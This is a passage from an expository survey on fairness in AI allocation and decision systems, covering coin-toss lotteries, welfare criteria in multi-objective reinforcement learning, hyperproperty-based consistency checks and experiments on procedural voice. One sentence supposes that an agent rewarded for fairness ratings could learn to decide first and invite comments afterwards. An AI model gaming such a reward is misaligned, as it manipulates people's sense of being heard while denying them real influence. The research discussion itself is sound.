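Diamond's case involves equally good options, but the conflict can also arise when one option is better. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, risk preferences and independence*, consider choices between pairs of payoffs, the first for "me" and the second for "you". Suppose I like (8, 5) at least as much as (7, 7), so I wouldn't give up 1 to make you better off by 2. Now suppose a coin is flipped. Heads gives me 1,000 and you nothing, and tails gives us whichever of the two pairs I choose. I might then prefer (7, 7) on tails, because you do so badly on heads. Independence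 rules this out. Fudenberg and Levine show that five leading economic models of concern for fairness cannot produce this pattern if they rank lotteries by expected utility.

The independence axiom also limits what history-based rewards can express. Subramani and colleagues apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to reinforcement learning. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries over trajectories matches the ranking by expected value of some function f(ξ) exactly when it satisfies independence and continuity (a condition about very small changes in probability). They wonder whether richer objectives are worth having if reasonable preferences ought to satisfy these axioms. Diamond's case is a reason to think richer objectives are worth having, at least when an agent allocates goods among several people.

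A similar point applies to the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who proposed that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues, examines this proposal and contains their theorem on temporal γ-indifference, an axiom added to the four standard ones. Turn-taking violates only the added axiom, so remembering who received what can remove the violation. The preference for tossing a coin violates independence, one of the four standard axioms, and the same memory does not remove that violation.

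### A concave function of expected utilities

An objective can favour the toss if it averages over runs before judging how equal people are. Borah describes a common approach, which applies a strictly concave function φ to each person's expected utility and adds the results:

J(π) = φ(E[u_1]) + ... + φ(E[u_n]).

If φ is the square root, the toss scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while giving the kidney to Ann scores √1 + √0 = 1. The toss scores higher only because the agent averages across runs before taking the square roots. If the agent takes the square roots in each run and then averages, the toss scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and the agent no longer prefers it.

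The same approach can produce weighted lotteries for unequal claims. Suppose c_i is the strength of person i's claim and p_i is that person's chance of the good. The sum of c_i × ln(p_i) is highest when the chances are proportional to the claims. For Piller's two workers, maximizing this sum gives a 51 to 49 draw when their claims are in that ratio, which he considers fair. But it also gives a 90 to 10 draw when their claims are 90 to 10, where he would let the harder worker go home without a draw.

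In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) sketch how an agent could learn to maximise such an objective. If the objective is a differentiable function of the expected returns, a policy-gradient method can increase it by adjusting the policy in small steps. When the function is a sum of square roots, each step increases a weighted sum of the expected returns, where person i's weight is 1/(2√E[u_i]). If the policy gives Ann the kidney 90% of the time, her weight is 0.53 and Ben's is 1.58, so training shifts the policy towards Ben. When their chances are equal, their weights are too. If the designer froze the weights there, the objective would become an ordinary expected return, and the agent would again be indifferent between tossing a coin and always choosing Ann.

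### Tossing again

The economist Mark Machina gave a version of Diamond's case in which a parent has one treat and two children. The parent tosses a coin and the daughter wins. The son then asks for another toss, pointing out that the parent prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister. If the parent considers only what is still undecided, the son seems to be right. Under the sum of the square roots of the children's chances, handing over the treat after the first toss scores 1 and a new toss scores 1.41. The same reasoning would apply after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

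The natural answer is that the son has already had his chance. Giving the daughter the treat after a fair toss is different from giving it to her without one. Before any toss, planning to toss twice is no better than planning to toss once, because each child's chance is one half either way.

An agent therefore has to evaluate the whole policy from the start and then follow it, or at least remember the toss. If it replanned each time from a state that showed only a treat and two children, it would keep tossing the coin. An agent that maximises ordinary expected return doesn't face this problem, because the best way for it to continue doesn't depend on what would have happened had the coin landed differently.

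### When a toss is worth the risk

A lottery gives people more equal prospects, but it also exposes them to risk. Suppose an allocator can give $100 to Ann or to Ben, or toss a coin for it. Two amounts determine which is better:

- The certainty equivalent, c, is the sum that Ann or Ben would find exactly as good as a half chance of $100.
- The equality equivalent, e, is the sum such that giving it to both people is, in the allocator's view, exactly as good as giving $100 to one and nothing to the other.

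Suppose the allocator ranks one plan above another whenever it gives everyone better prospects, and treats two plans as equally good if each person's prospects are equally good under both. Then tossing is as good as giving c to both, and giving the money outright is as good as giving e to both. So the toss is better exactly when c is greater than e, which means the allocator is more averse to inequality than Ann and Ben are to risk.

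If Ann and Ben don't mind risk, c is $50. Any aversion to inequality in money puts e below $50, so the toss is better. If they do mind risk and c is $40, an allocator who is neutral about inequality has e = $50 and should give the money outright. Harsanyi's indifference is the case where c equals e. For example, suppose each person's utility from x dollars is √x and the allocator adds up utilities. A half chance of $100 is worth 5 units of utility, the same as $25 for certain, so c is $25. Giving $100 to one person yields 10 units in total, the same as giving $25 to each, so e is also $25.

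People may also differ in their attitudes to risk. The toss is better if e is below everyone's certainty equivalent and worse if e is above everyone's. If e is between them, whether the toss is better depends on how the allocator weighs one person's prospects against another's.

Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, think it can be rational to value a half chance of a good at less than half the good's value. Suppose Ann and Ben value a half chance of the kidney at a quarter of its value. The toss then gives them 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total, while giving one of them the kidney outright yields 1. An allocator who added up the values of people's prospects would avoid lotteries. One who added the square roots of those values would be indifferent, because √0.25 + √0.25 = 1. The case for tossing would be stronger if people valued having a chance for its own sake, as some theories of chance-sensitive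 utility allow.

### Both or neither

A function of people's expected utilities does not depend on how their outcomes are correlated. Suppose the hospital can accept one kidney now and toss a coin for it, or wait for a donor who is equally likely to provide two kidneys or none. Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of a transplant either way, but under the first plan exactly one of them gets a kidney, and under the second either both do or neither does.

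Someone who dislikes unequal results would prefer to wait, while someone who wants to be certain of saving a life would accept the kidney now. Neither preference can come from a function of the two expected utilities alone, because both plans give (0.5, 0.5).

| Criterion | Give it to Ann | Toss for one kidney | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots of expected utilities | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
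| Lower of the two expected utilities | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of the lower utility | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the last two criteria | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The lower of the two expected utilities reflects whether chances are fair, while the expected value of the lower utility reflects whether results are equal. Neither measure reflects both, and only their average distinguishes all three plans.

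Fudenberg and Levine prove a more general conflict, again for someone who ranks coin flips over payoffs for "me" and "you". They show that no transitive ranking has all three of these properties:

- Ex post fairness: in some cases, I prefer that we do well or badly together rather than that one of us does well and the other badly.
- State independence: it makes no difference which result goes with heads and which with tails.
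- Correlation invariance: if your two possible payoffs stay the same, my ranking of lotteries over my own payoffs doesn't depend on which of yours goes with heads.

To prove this, suppose I prefer (0, 0) on heads and (1, 1) on tails to (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. If we swap your payoffs between heads and tails in both options, correlation invariance implies that I must prefer (0, 1) on heads and (1, 0) on tails to (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. These are the original options with heads and tails exchanged, but my preference between them has reversed, which contradicts state independence.

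The most natural property to give up is correlation invariance. Fudenberg and Levine do this by combining a score for people's expected payoffs with the expected score of their actual payoffs, as in the last row of the table, so their formula reflects both kinds of fairness. But an allocator whose decision affects only Ann's prospects would then need to know how her luck is correlated with Ben's.

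### Two criteria in multi-objective learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the agent receives several rewards at once, face the same choice. Let G_i be person i's return in one run and W a welfare function. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set out the two main criteria:

- Scalarised expected returns: the agent maximises W(E[G_1], ..., E[G_n]), the welfare of the average results.
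- Expected scalarised returns: the agent maximises E[W(G_1, ..., G_n)], the average welfare of the actual results.

The two criteria agree if W is a weighted sum, but otherwise may favour different policies. Mertens and colleagues recommend the welfare of average results when a process runs many times, such as when a company edits large numbers of videos each day. For a patient treated once, they recommend average welfare, because the patient won't experience the average result. By this reasoning, a hospital with one kidney should not judge a toss by its average results. Diamond's argument supports doing so anyway, because Ben has a claim to a chance even though he has only one opportunity and later tosses won't make up for a loss.

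The criteria become more alike when allocation repeats. If two people in a household toss a coin for one dessert, each can expect half a dessert, but the loser gets none. If they do this every week for 100 weeks, each can expect 50 desserts, and the one who gets fewer receives about 46 on average.

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) choose average welfare over the welfare of average results. They compare two policies for two people. One gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always gives each person slightly less than 0.5. They measure welfare by the geometric mean, √(G_1 × G_2), which ranks individual results in the same order as Nash welfare. The random policy scores higher on the welfare of average results, at 0.5, but its welfare is 0 in every run. Fan and colleagues don't want to call a policy fair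 if it is unfair every time and equal only on average.

This is a strong objection when the agent could divide the good almost equally. It doesn't apply to the kidney case, because every available result is unequal. The geometric mean of welfare is 0 whatever the hospital does, so it can't help the hospital choose between a coin toss and a favour.

The choice between the product and its square root, the geometric mean, also matters once the agent averages over runs. Suppose an agent can give two people 2 each for certain, or take a gamble that gives them 3 each or 0.5 each with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average product (4.625 against 4), but the safe option has the higher average geometric mean (2 against 1.75). A designer who asks for "expected Nash welfare" therefore has to specify which version they mean.

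Average welfare is also harder to maximise. Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy with the highest average Nash welfare is APX-hard, meaning that even approximating the best policy beyond some fixed accuracy is computationally intractable. In their proof, an agent receives items one at a time and gives each to one of n people. A good policy would solve the problem of dividing indivisible goods to maximise Nash welfare, which was already known to be APX-hard. The problem is therefore hard even when the environment is deterministic and small enough to describe in a table.

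An agent can efficiently find the random policy that maximises welfare calculated from each person's average result. Randomising works much like dividing each item into fractions, since a 30% chance of a bicycle counts as 0.3 of a bicycle. Maximising Nash welfare then makes people's chances envy-free, just as it does their shares of divisible goods. Nobody prefers another person's chances to their own, although someone may envy the winner after the draw.

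Maximizing the welfare of average results may require a random policy, as with the kidney, whereas maximizing average welfare may require the running totals that Siddique and colleagues add to the state. Fan and colleagues' learning method separately estimates each person's future rewards, adds what that person has already received, and picks the action with the highest resulting welfare.

Mertens and colleagues argue that both criteria can matter in one problem. They describe a company that assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A high dose in one day can harm a worker, and so can the total over a month or a low average dose over years. They say researchers have not optimised for effects on several timescales at once. In economics, Fudenberg and Levine had already combined average welfare with the welfare of averages, though only for simple choices between coin flips.

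### What each objective can express

Subramani and colleagues include both criteria in their comparison of 17 ways to specify an objective. They call the welfare of averages "outer" multi-objective reinforcement learning and average welfare "inner", because its welfare function is inside the expectation. They proved that inner objectives can express exactly the same rankings of policies as history-based rewards, and that outer objectives can express all of these rankings and more. Their results cover policies that depend only on the current state, but history-based rewards also can't express the additional rankings when policies use memory.

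Only an outer objective can express a ranking based on a minimum chance. Suppose a housing office wants every eligible family to have at least a 20% chance of a flat and is indifferent to any increase above that. A function of the history can reward runs in which a particular family gets a flat, but then raising that family's chance from 20% to 30% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. An outer objective can give full marks at 20% and nothing extra for higher chances.

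The full power of outer objectives depends on having enough reward functions. Subramani and colleagues allow one for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 500 for 10 states and 5 actions. They accept that specifying and optimising so many may be infeasible, but a few well-chosen rewards can be enough. The two plans for the kidneys had the same score because the hospital tracked only Ann's utility and Ben's. Suppose it adds a third reward, R_3, that is 1 when they get the same result and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0 for the toss and 1 for both or neither. The objective √E[u_1] + √E[u_2] + ½E[R_3] gives 1.41 to the toss and 1.91 to both or neither.

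Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can do much less. If it ranks policies the same way as some function of people's expected returns, then a weighted sum of their rewards also gives that ranking. They compare this with a version of Harsanyi's theorem that has no impartial observer. In that version, if society ranks lotteries by expected utility and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone's expected utility is the same in both, then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. An engineer who combines several people's rewards into one Markov reward therefore takes the position that Diamond criticised, even without intending to.

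Their result rules out ranking policies by the lowest expected return anyone receives, unless the same person always receives it. It also rules out maximising one person's expected return subject to a minimum for another, except in trivial cases. Adding memory to the state doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the larger state too.

Skalse and Abate also proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, the return from one is a constant plus a positive multiple of the return from the other. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's. But the result covers every sequence of states and actions, including many that can't occur in a given environment. They point out that the restriction disappears if the environment is shaped like a tree, so that only one history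 leads to each final state. Storing the whole run in the state gives the environment this shape, which is why memory can make average welfare Markov but not the welfare of averages.

### Whether people value chances

Fudenberg and Levine cite several experiments, including games with lotteries by Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels, as evidence that people care about ex ante fairness. One design, the probabilistic dictator game, closely resembles Diamond's case. A player receives a fixed sum that she can't share, but she can give the other player any probability of receiving all of it. Borah reports that in experiments by Krawczyk and Le Lec and by Brock, Lange and Ozbay, a significant portion of players gave away some probability, and that the average was about 0.1.

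These choices are hard to explain if people care only about who gets the money. Suppose a player assigns value a to keeping the money and value b to the other player getting it. If she gives the other player a probability p of getting it, her expected utility is (1 − p)a + pb, which changes at a constant rate as p rises. She should therefore give away no chance if a is greater than b, and the whole chance if b is greater than a. Giving away a 10% chance makes sense only if a and b are equal, which is unlikely for many players.

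Even so, the results don't show that people would use a coin toss to allocate a kidney. The player has a stake in the result, and an average of 0.1 is far from an equal chance. Some players may have wanted to seem generous while giving up little. One player gets everything in every possible result, so the game also doesn't show how people would trade fair chances against fair results.

Economists have usually attributed the concern for fair chances to an impartial observer rather than to the people affected. Borah argues that if people themselves care about procedures, an allocator should take their attitudes into account. In his example, Tom would rather have a 90% chance of getting a kidney, with a 10% chance for Bob, than get it for certain. On this view, a lottery's value depends partly on whose interests are at stake. If neither patient cared about chances and the allocator added up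 their expected utilities, there would be no reason to hold a lottery.

Skalse and Abate note that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward to their data. If that reward depended only on who got the money, the algorithm would have to treat the dictators' gifts of a 10% chance as mistakes, and an agent trained on the reward would keep the money every time.

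## Treating like cases alike

Two people can both accept a coin toss as a reason for treating them differently, but people usually object when an official treats two people differently for no reason, for instance by lending to one applicant and refusing another in the same circumstances. Judging whether a lender treats like cases alike means comparing two decisions, which may be years apart. One may be hypothetical, as when a woman complains that the bank would have approved her loan if she had been a man.

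### Two applicants in separate runs

Suppose Rosa and Idris are alike in every respect that matters for a loan. In each run, a lending agent accepts (1) or rejects (0) one applicant, who is equally likely to be Rosa or Idris. A policy (a, b) gives decision a to Rosa and b to Idris. By the standard of consistency, (1, 1) and (0, 0) are better than (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Let f(Rosa, 1) be the score of a run in which the agent accepts Rosa, and so on for the other runs. The expected return is

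J(a, b) = ½f(Rosa, a) + ½f(Idris, b).

Adding up the returns of the two consistent policies gives

J(1, 1) + J(0, 0) = ½[f(Rosa, 1) + f(Idris, 1) + f(Rosa, 0) + f(Idris, 0)] = J(1, 0) + J(0, 1).

As in the turn-taking example, the sums are equal, so no reward on single runs can rank both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones. J(1, 1) exceeds J(1, 0) only if accepting Idris scores higher than rejecting him, but J(0, 0) exceeds J(0, 1) only if rejecting him scores higher.

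A history-based reward does no better, because f can already be any function of the whole run, and no record of Idris's run shows what the agent would have done with Rosa. The difficulty disappears if Rosa and Idris apply in the same run and the agent remembers its first decision, as in the physiotherapist's case. A reward of 1 for matching that decision gives 1 to both consistent policies and 0 to the others. But if the agent wrongly rejects Rosa, this reward also encourages it to reject Idris. It also can't help with the woman's complaint, because the man she compares herself with never applied.

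One could object to ranking (0, 0) above (0, 1) because, if both applicants deserve a loan, one correct decision seems better than none. A reward for each correct decision would also rank (0, 1) higher. The proof matters more for borderline applicants, for whom either decision would be acceptable but treating the two differently would not.

Maximizing an ordinary reward can still produce consistent decisions. If f depends only on facts relevant to the loan, and Rosa and Idris are alike in those facts, the best decision for Rosa is also the best for Idris. But if accepting and rejecting score the same, all four policies tie, including the two that accept one applicant and reject the other, and the agent has no reason to be consistent.

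A nonlinear function of expected rewards can represent consistency. Let p be the chance that the agent accepts an application from Rosa, and q the chance that it accepts one from Idris. Each is proportional to the expected value of a separate reward, so a designer can score the policy by −(p − q)², which is 0 when the chances are equal and negative otherwise.

### Properties of sets of runs

Computer security researchers had already studied requirements that can't be judged from any single run of a system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces, where a trace is the record of one run. A system satisfies the property if all its traces belong to the set, so each run can be checked separately. A ban on writing to the network after reading a file is one example. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set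 of all traces the system can produce is one of those sets.

One hyperproperty, called observational determinism, protects secrets. If two runs start the same as far as an ordinary user can see, they must continue to look the same to that user, whatever secret data they contain. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, expresses this with a formula that amounts to the following:

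for all runs π and π′, if l_π = l_π′, then o_π = o_π′ at every step,

where l is the public input and o is the output. If l instead stands for the facts relevant to a loan and o for the bank's decision, the formula requires the bank to treat like cases alike. An applicant's race or family connections take the place of the secret data.

Some hyperproperties are easy to pursue with a reward. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples limits the mean response time over all runs to one second. One slow run doesn't break this limit, because faster runs can offset it. If each run contains one request, a reward equal to minus the response time ranks systems by their mean response time. Consistency is harder because the value of one decision depends on the decision in another run.

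### Checking pairs with two copies

Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, apply this idea to neural networks that classify people. In their definition, a network h is individually fair if, for all possible applicants x and x′,

if |x_i − x_i′| ≤ δ_i for every feature i, then h(x) = h(x′).

The tolerance δ_i is how far two people can differ in feature i and still count as alike. If designers allow any difference in race and none in other features, the definition requires the same decision for people who differ only in race. It takes two traces to show that the network is unfair, where a trace is one applicant's details and the resulting decision.

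Khedr and Shoukry search for such pairs by placing two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights and no connections between them. One copy receives x and the other x′, and a final layer outputs |h(x) − h(x′)|. Standard verification software then searches for two similar applicants for whom the output is 1. If none exist, the original network is fair by this definition. Finkbeiner describes the general technique, self-composition, which runs k copies of a system alongside a monitor that detects violations. With two copies, a property of pairs of runs can be checked on single runs of the combined system.

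Khedr and Shoukry found that checking fairness only near known applicants can be misleading. They trained a network on the Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict income, and scaled the features to between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.03, the network scored 100% for fairness near the training data, but when they divided all possible applicants into groups by features such as occupation, only 66% of the groups had no unfair pair.

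They also trained networks to be fairer by adding a penalty to the usual average prediction error. The penalty is an upper limit on how far the two copies' scores can differ. The proof about Rosa and Idris doesn't apply to this penalty, because it depends on the whole network and isn't part of the average over examples. When people counted as alike only if they differed in nothing but a sensitive attribute, certified fairness on the Adult data rose from 2% to 98%, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.3%.

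The results were weaker on a law school dataset with a broader definition of likeness. Certified fairness rose from 7% to 52%, but accuracy fell by almost eight percentage points, and the share of people who got the positive label fell from 22% to 9%. Khedr and Shoukry track this share because a network can be perfectly consistent by giving everyone the same label. Their penalty may encourage this, because the upper limit, as they write it, covers all pairs of applicants, alike or not, and can reach zero only if everyone gets the same score. The useful guarantees therefore come from verifying the network after training. But *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that verification alone doesn't make a network any fairer.

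### Equal chances or equal decisions

A designer could also train a reinforcement learner on paired runs, each containing Rosa's case and Idris's, with a reward of 1 if the decisions match. The two copies of the agent deciding the cases would have to follow the same policy, and each could see only its own case. Otherwise the agent could learn to repeat Rosa's decision for Idris, which wouldn't help when Idris applied alone.

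Suppose a random policy independently accepts two like applicants with probabilities p and q. If the reward is 1 when the two decisions match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). An agent that tosses a fair coin for every applicant scores only ½, although all its applicants have the same chance. Under the score −(p − q)², that agent gets 0, the maximum, as does an agent that accepts everybody. Designers who think lotteries can be fair therefore have reason to compare chances rather than decisions.

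Equal chances are also easier to check. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) study questions such as whether an agent reaches a given state with the same probability from two different starting points. They turn the gap between the two probabilities into an expected reward and compute its lowest and highest values over all policies. If both values lie between −ε and ε, no policy can make the probabilities differ by more than ε. Checking that pairs of runs agree at every step generally requires the doubled system, which takes more computation. No algorithm can settle every case in the general logics that cover both kinds of requirement.

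### Learning from a hyperproperty

Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, turn hyperproperties into rewards for several agents that learn together. The designer writes the requirement in HyperLTL, a logic for statements about how several runs unfold over time. The method then has three steps:

1. It removes any claim that a suitable run exists. Suppose that for every path a firefighter might take, there must be a suitable path for a medic. HYPRL replaces this with a function that produces the medic's path from the firefighter's, a step that logicians call Skolemization.
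2. It replaces true and false with a number, called robustness, that measures how comfortably the runs meet the requirement. If two agents' energy levels must differ by less than 10, the robustness is 10 minus the difference. For a condition that must always hold, HYPRL takes the lowest value over time, and for one that must hold eventually, the highest.
3. It lines up the runs step by step and uses the robustness so far as the reward. A standard learning algorithm does the rest.

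In one test, a firefighter and a medic had to put out fires and rescue victims on a grid while staying close together. The medic couldn't enter a burning square until the firefighter had put out the fire. On a 3 × 3 grid, agents trained with HYPRL rescued everyone in about 144 steps, compared with 787 for agents trained on a hand-written reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, HYPRL's agents took about 8,060 steps, and the comparison agents failed to finish within 10,000. But in the paper's appendix, agents trained on a different hand-written reward took about 7,060, so HYPRL's advantage on the larger grid depends on which reward it is compared with.

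Hsu and colleagues also tested HYPRL on three other problems:

- On four maps where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding, HYPRL's agents needed fewer steps on three maps than agents with a "shield" that blocks unsafe moves. The shielded agents never collided, whereas HYPRL's sometimes did on two of the maps.
- In a treasure-hunting game, HYPRL's agents collected more treasure per step than agents trained on a standard reward.
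- In a puzzle where players line up dominoes so that the top and bottom rows spell the same word, HYPRL found more solutions than hand-written rewards did.

The only fairness test had two agents sharing one resource on a 4 × 4 grid. Both had to keep gaining access to it, and their totals had to stay within 10 units of each other. After training, each agent got about 40 to 45 units in 100 steps, compared with 50 each under the best equal split. Hand-written rewards either left a larger gap between the agents or achieved a lower combined total.

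This is evidence that a learner can share a resource evenly, but not that it can treat separate cases alike. Both agents were in the same environment, and the combined run showed what each received, much as if Rosa and Idris had applied together. Each agent also had its own policy. To adapt the method to a lender, designers would have to use one policy for both cases and hide each case from the copy of the policy deciding the other. HYPRL doesn't support agents that learn without access to all agents' observations and rewards, although *HyPOLE* (2026) extends hyperproperty-guided learning to agents with only partial observations.

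Hsu and colleagues argue that maximising robustness as a reward also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement, but this can fail when results depend on chance. Suppose the agents' totals must be no more than 10 apart, and robustness is 10 minus the gap. One policy always leaves the totals 9 apart, while another leaves them equal half the time and 12 apart otherwise. The first always meets the requirement and has a robustness of 1. The second breaks it half the time but has a higher average robustness, ½ × 10 + ½ × (−2) = 4.

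### Deciding which cases are alike

All these methods depend on someone defining which cases are alike. On the law school data, a network trained without the fairness penalty was certified fair for 7% of groups under the broader definition and 34% under the stricter one, which requires people to be identical apart from a sensitive attribute. The stricter definition can miss discrimination. A bank that uses postcodes instead of race would satisfy a rule that compares people who differ only in race, even if postcodes reveal race almost perfectly.

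Tolerances cause a different problem. Suppose a bank counts two applicants as alike if their incomes differ by at most £1,000 and nothing else differs. Someone on £20,000 must then get the same decision as someone on £21,000, who must get the same decision as someone on £22,000, and so on. After 40 steps, the bank must treat someone on £60,000 like someone on £20,000. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) avoids this by applying the requirement only where the network is confident in its decision, which exempts borderline cases. A bank could also raise the chance of acceptance gradually, by 2.5 percentage points for each £1,000, but it would then be deciding loans partly at random.

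The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cases. A thousand decisions make 499,500 pairs, and ten thousand make almost 50 million. Finkbeiner notes that monitoring software can skip many comparisons if the relation between runs is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The bank could then keep one past decision for each type of applicant and compare new decisions with it. This shortcut fails when cases count as alike within a tolerance, because that relation isn't transitive. Verification software doesn't have to list every pair, but Khedr and Shoukry's search is still NP-hard.

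A decision-maker can pass a perfect check for consistency and still make wrong decisions. A bank that rejects everyone from a poor district would pass, as long as district is one of the features that determine which applicants count as alike. If the bank began approving some of the creditworthy applicants from that district, it would make fewer wrong decisions but would no longer be consistent.

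## Voice and the legitimacy of a decision

A bank can treat like cases alike and still refuse to let any applicant explain a missed payment. Its applicants would lack voice, the chance to state one's case or influence a decision before or while someone makes it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the opportunity to be heard and to contest the other side's evidence as a cornerstone of a fair trial. A hearing can bring out facts the decision-maker would have missed. People disagree about whether a hearing has any other value, and about whether a fair procedure gives anyone the right to decide.

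### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice:

- Perfect: there is an independent standard for a just result, and a procedure that guarantees it. If everyone should get an equal slice of cake, the person who cuts it can take the last slice.
- Imperfect: there is an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a well-run trial can go wrong.
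- Pure: there is no independent standard. Whatever results from a fair procedure is fair, provided that people actually follow it. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets that people enter freely.

Only pure procedural justice makes the procedure matter beyond its results. A machine that cut equal slices would do as well as the rule that whoever cuts the cake takes the last slice. A more accurate way of finding the guilty would be better than a trial by the standard Rawls mentions. But nobody can tell whether gamblers' final holdings are fair just by looking at them, because the same sums could have come from honest bets or theft. If an agent calculated a likely set of winnings and handed out the money without any betting, the result would not be fair in Rawls's sense.

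Rewarding results can therefore suit perfect and imperfect procedural justice, if the designer can check results against the standard. For pure procedural justice, the reward must depend at least on the history of how the result was reached. Rawls's classification concerns what makes a result just, so it doesn't fully settle when a court owes someone a hearing. A person could accept that a trial is an imperfect way of finding the guilty and still think the defendant should be heard when the evidence is already conclusive.

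### Perceived fairness and the right to decide

Psychologists mostly study how fair a procedure seems to people. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, define procedural justice as the perceived fairness of a decision-making process. The legitimacy that matters to many political philosophers is a rightful claim to decide. A government that rigs an election doesn't gain the right to govern by convincing everyone that it won, and an honestly elected council keeps that right even if a false rumour persuades voters that it cheated.

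*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) proposes a measure of equal voice for AI agents and defends it as a principle of legitimacy. It describes legitimacy as whether people see decisions as rightful and acceptable. It also appeals to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it could not reasonably reject it. These two ideas are easy to confuse, but a survey can show only whether people accept a decision, not whether it would be reasonable for them to reject it.

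### Experiments on voice

Caiata and colleagues retell a story from the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler about a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The judge dismissed the case, which was the best result she could have had, but she left angry because the judge never heard the evidence she had brought.

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the experimental study of how people judge a procedure's fairness. They compared ways of running mock trials and other disputes, including adversarial hearings, where each side presents its own evidence, and hearings where the court's investigator controls the evidence. People tended to find the adversarial hearing fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the process, such as choosing which evidence to present, from control over the decision. They thought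 people want to present their own evidence mainly because it helps them get a fair result.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether that explanation was enough. In their experiment, 179 students were about to do a task for which an experimenter set the goal. Some gave their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke afterwards still gave higher ratings than those who gave no opinion, even though the decision had already been made. Students' sense of control explained some, but not all, of the benefit of voice.

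This is good evidence that people value voice for more than its effect on the decision. It also shows that letting people comment raises fairness ratings even when the comments come too late to matter. An agent rewarded for high fairness ratings might therefore learn to decide first and invite comments later.

*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) separated the two motives differently. In its two studies, people appraised their own written assignment after being randomly assigned one of three levels of promised influence over the evaluation. The more people appreciated the chance to speak, the more just they found the process. The researchers did not randomly assign appreciation, so this link could run in either direction. In AI hiring, an applicant might want a right of appeal only because appeals correct mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for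 error correction?* (2026) examines this possibility with a conjoint experiment, which asks people to judge options whose features vary.

### Different procedures with the same results

Experiments on voice rarely hold everything else fixed, because people who have spoken may expect a better result. Lotteries have a similar problem, since Diamond's coin toss changes people's chances as well as the procedure. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely procedural preferences*, tried to remove this difference. In their experiment, a proposer chose between two ways of dividing 200 units with a responder. One gave 100 to each, and the other gave the proposer 20 and the responder 180. The responder got at least half either way and so had little reason to object. There were three procedures:

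- In the dictator game, the proposer's choice took effect. The responder could agree or disagree, but this changed nothing.
- In the yes-no game, the responder accepted or rejected the proposal without seeing it. If the responder rejected it, both got nothing.
- In the ultimatum game, the responder saw the proposal first and could then accept or reject it, with the same penalty for rejection.

Each participant compared the ultimatum game with one of the other two. They made choices in both roles and reported what they expected the other player to do. Some participants chose the same actions in both games and were sure that the other player would too, so they expected identical results. These participants should have been indifferent, but they were willing to pay for one procedure over the other. Most often, they preferred the yes-no or dictator game to a coin flip between that game and the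 ultimatum game.

Part of the reason seems to be moral. Participants also took a test of which considerations they used to judge whether an action was right. Those who appealed more to equal rights were more likely to prefer either the yes-no game or the ultimatum game to a coin flip between the two. Chlaß and colleagues note that the yes-no game distributes decision rights equally and the ultimatum game gives both players full information.

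Other participants seem to have cared about convenience. How simple and efficient people thought the procedures were was related to choices of the dictator game and to responders' choices of the yes-no game. Those who chose the dictator game gave up the responder's veto, apparently because they didn't expect it to change anything and the responder could still express an opinion. So a designer can't assume that people will prefer procedures that give them more control.

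### Dividing food with an algorithm

Lee and colleagues had 71 people, in 23 groups of two to seven, use Spliddit's algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. People entered their valuations separately, saw who got what, and rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7. They rated it again after an interface explained how the algorithm worked and showed everyone's valuations. Participants then tried out other divisions individually, discussed them as a group, and could change the result before rating it a third time.

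| What people rated | Algorithm's result | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, 44 people who first thought it fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, 27 people who first thought it less fair | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's division, 28 people who first thought it fair | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's division, 43 people who first thought it less fair | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

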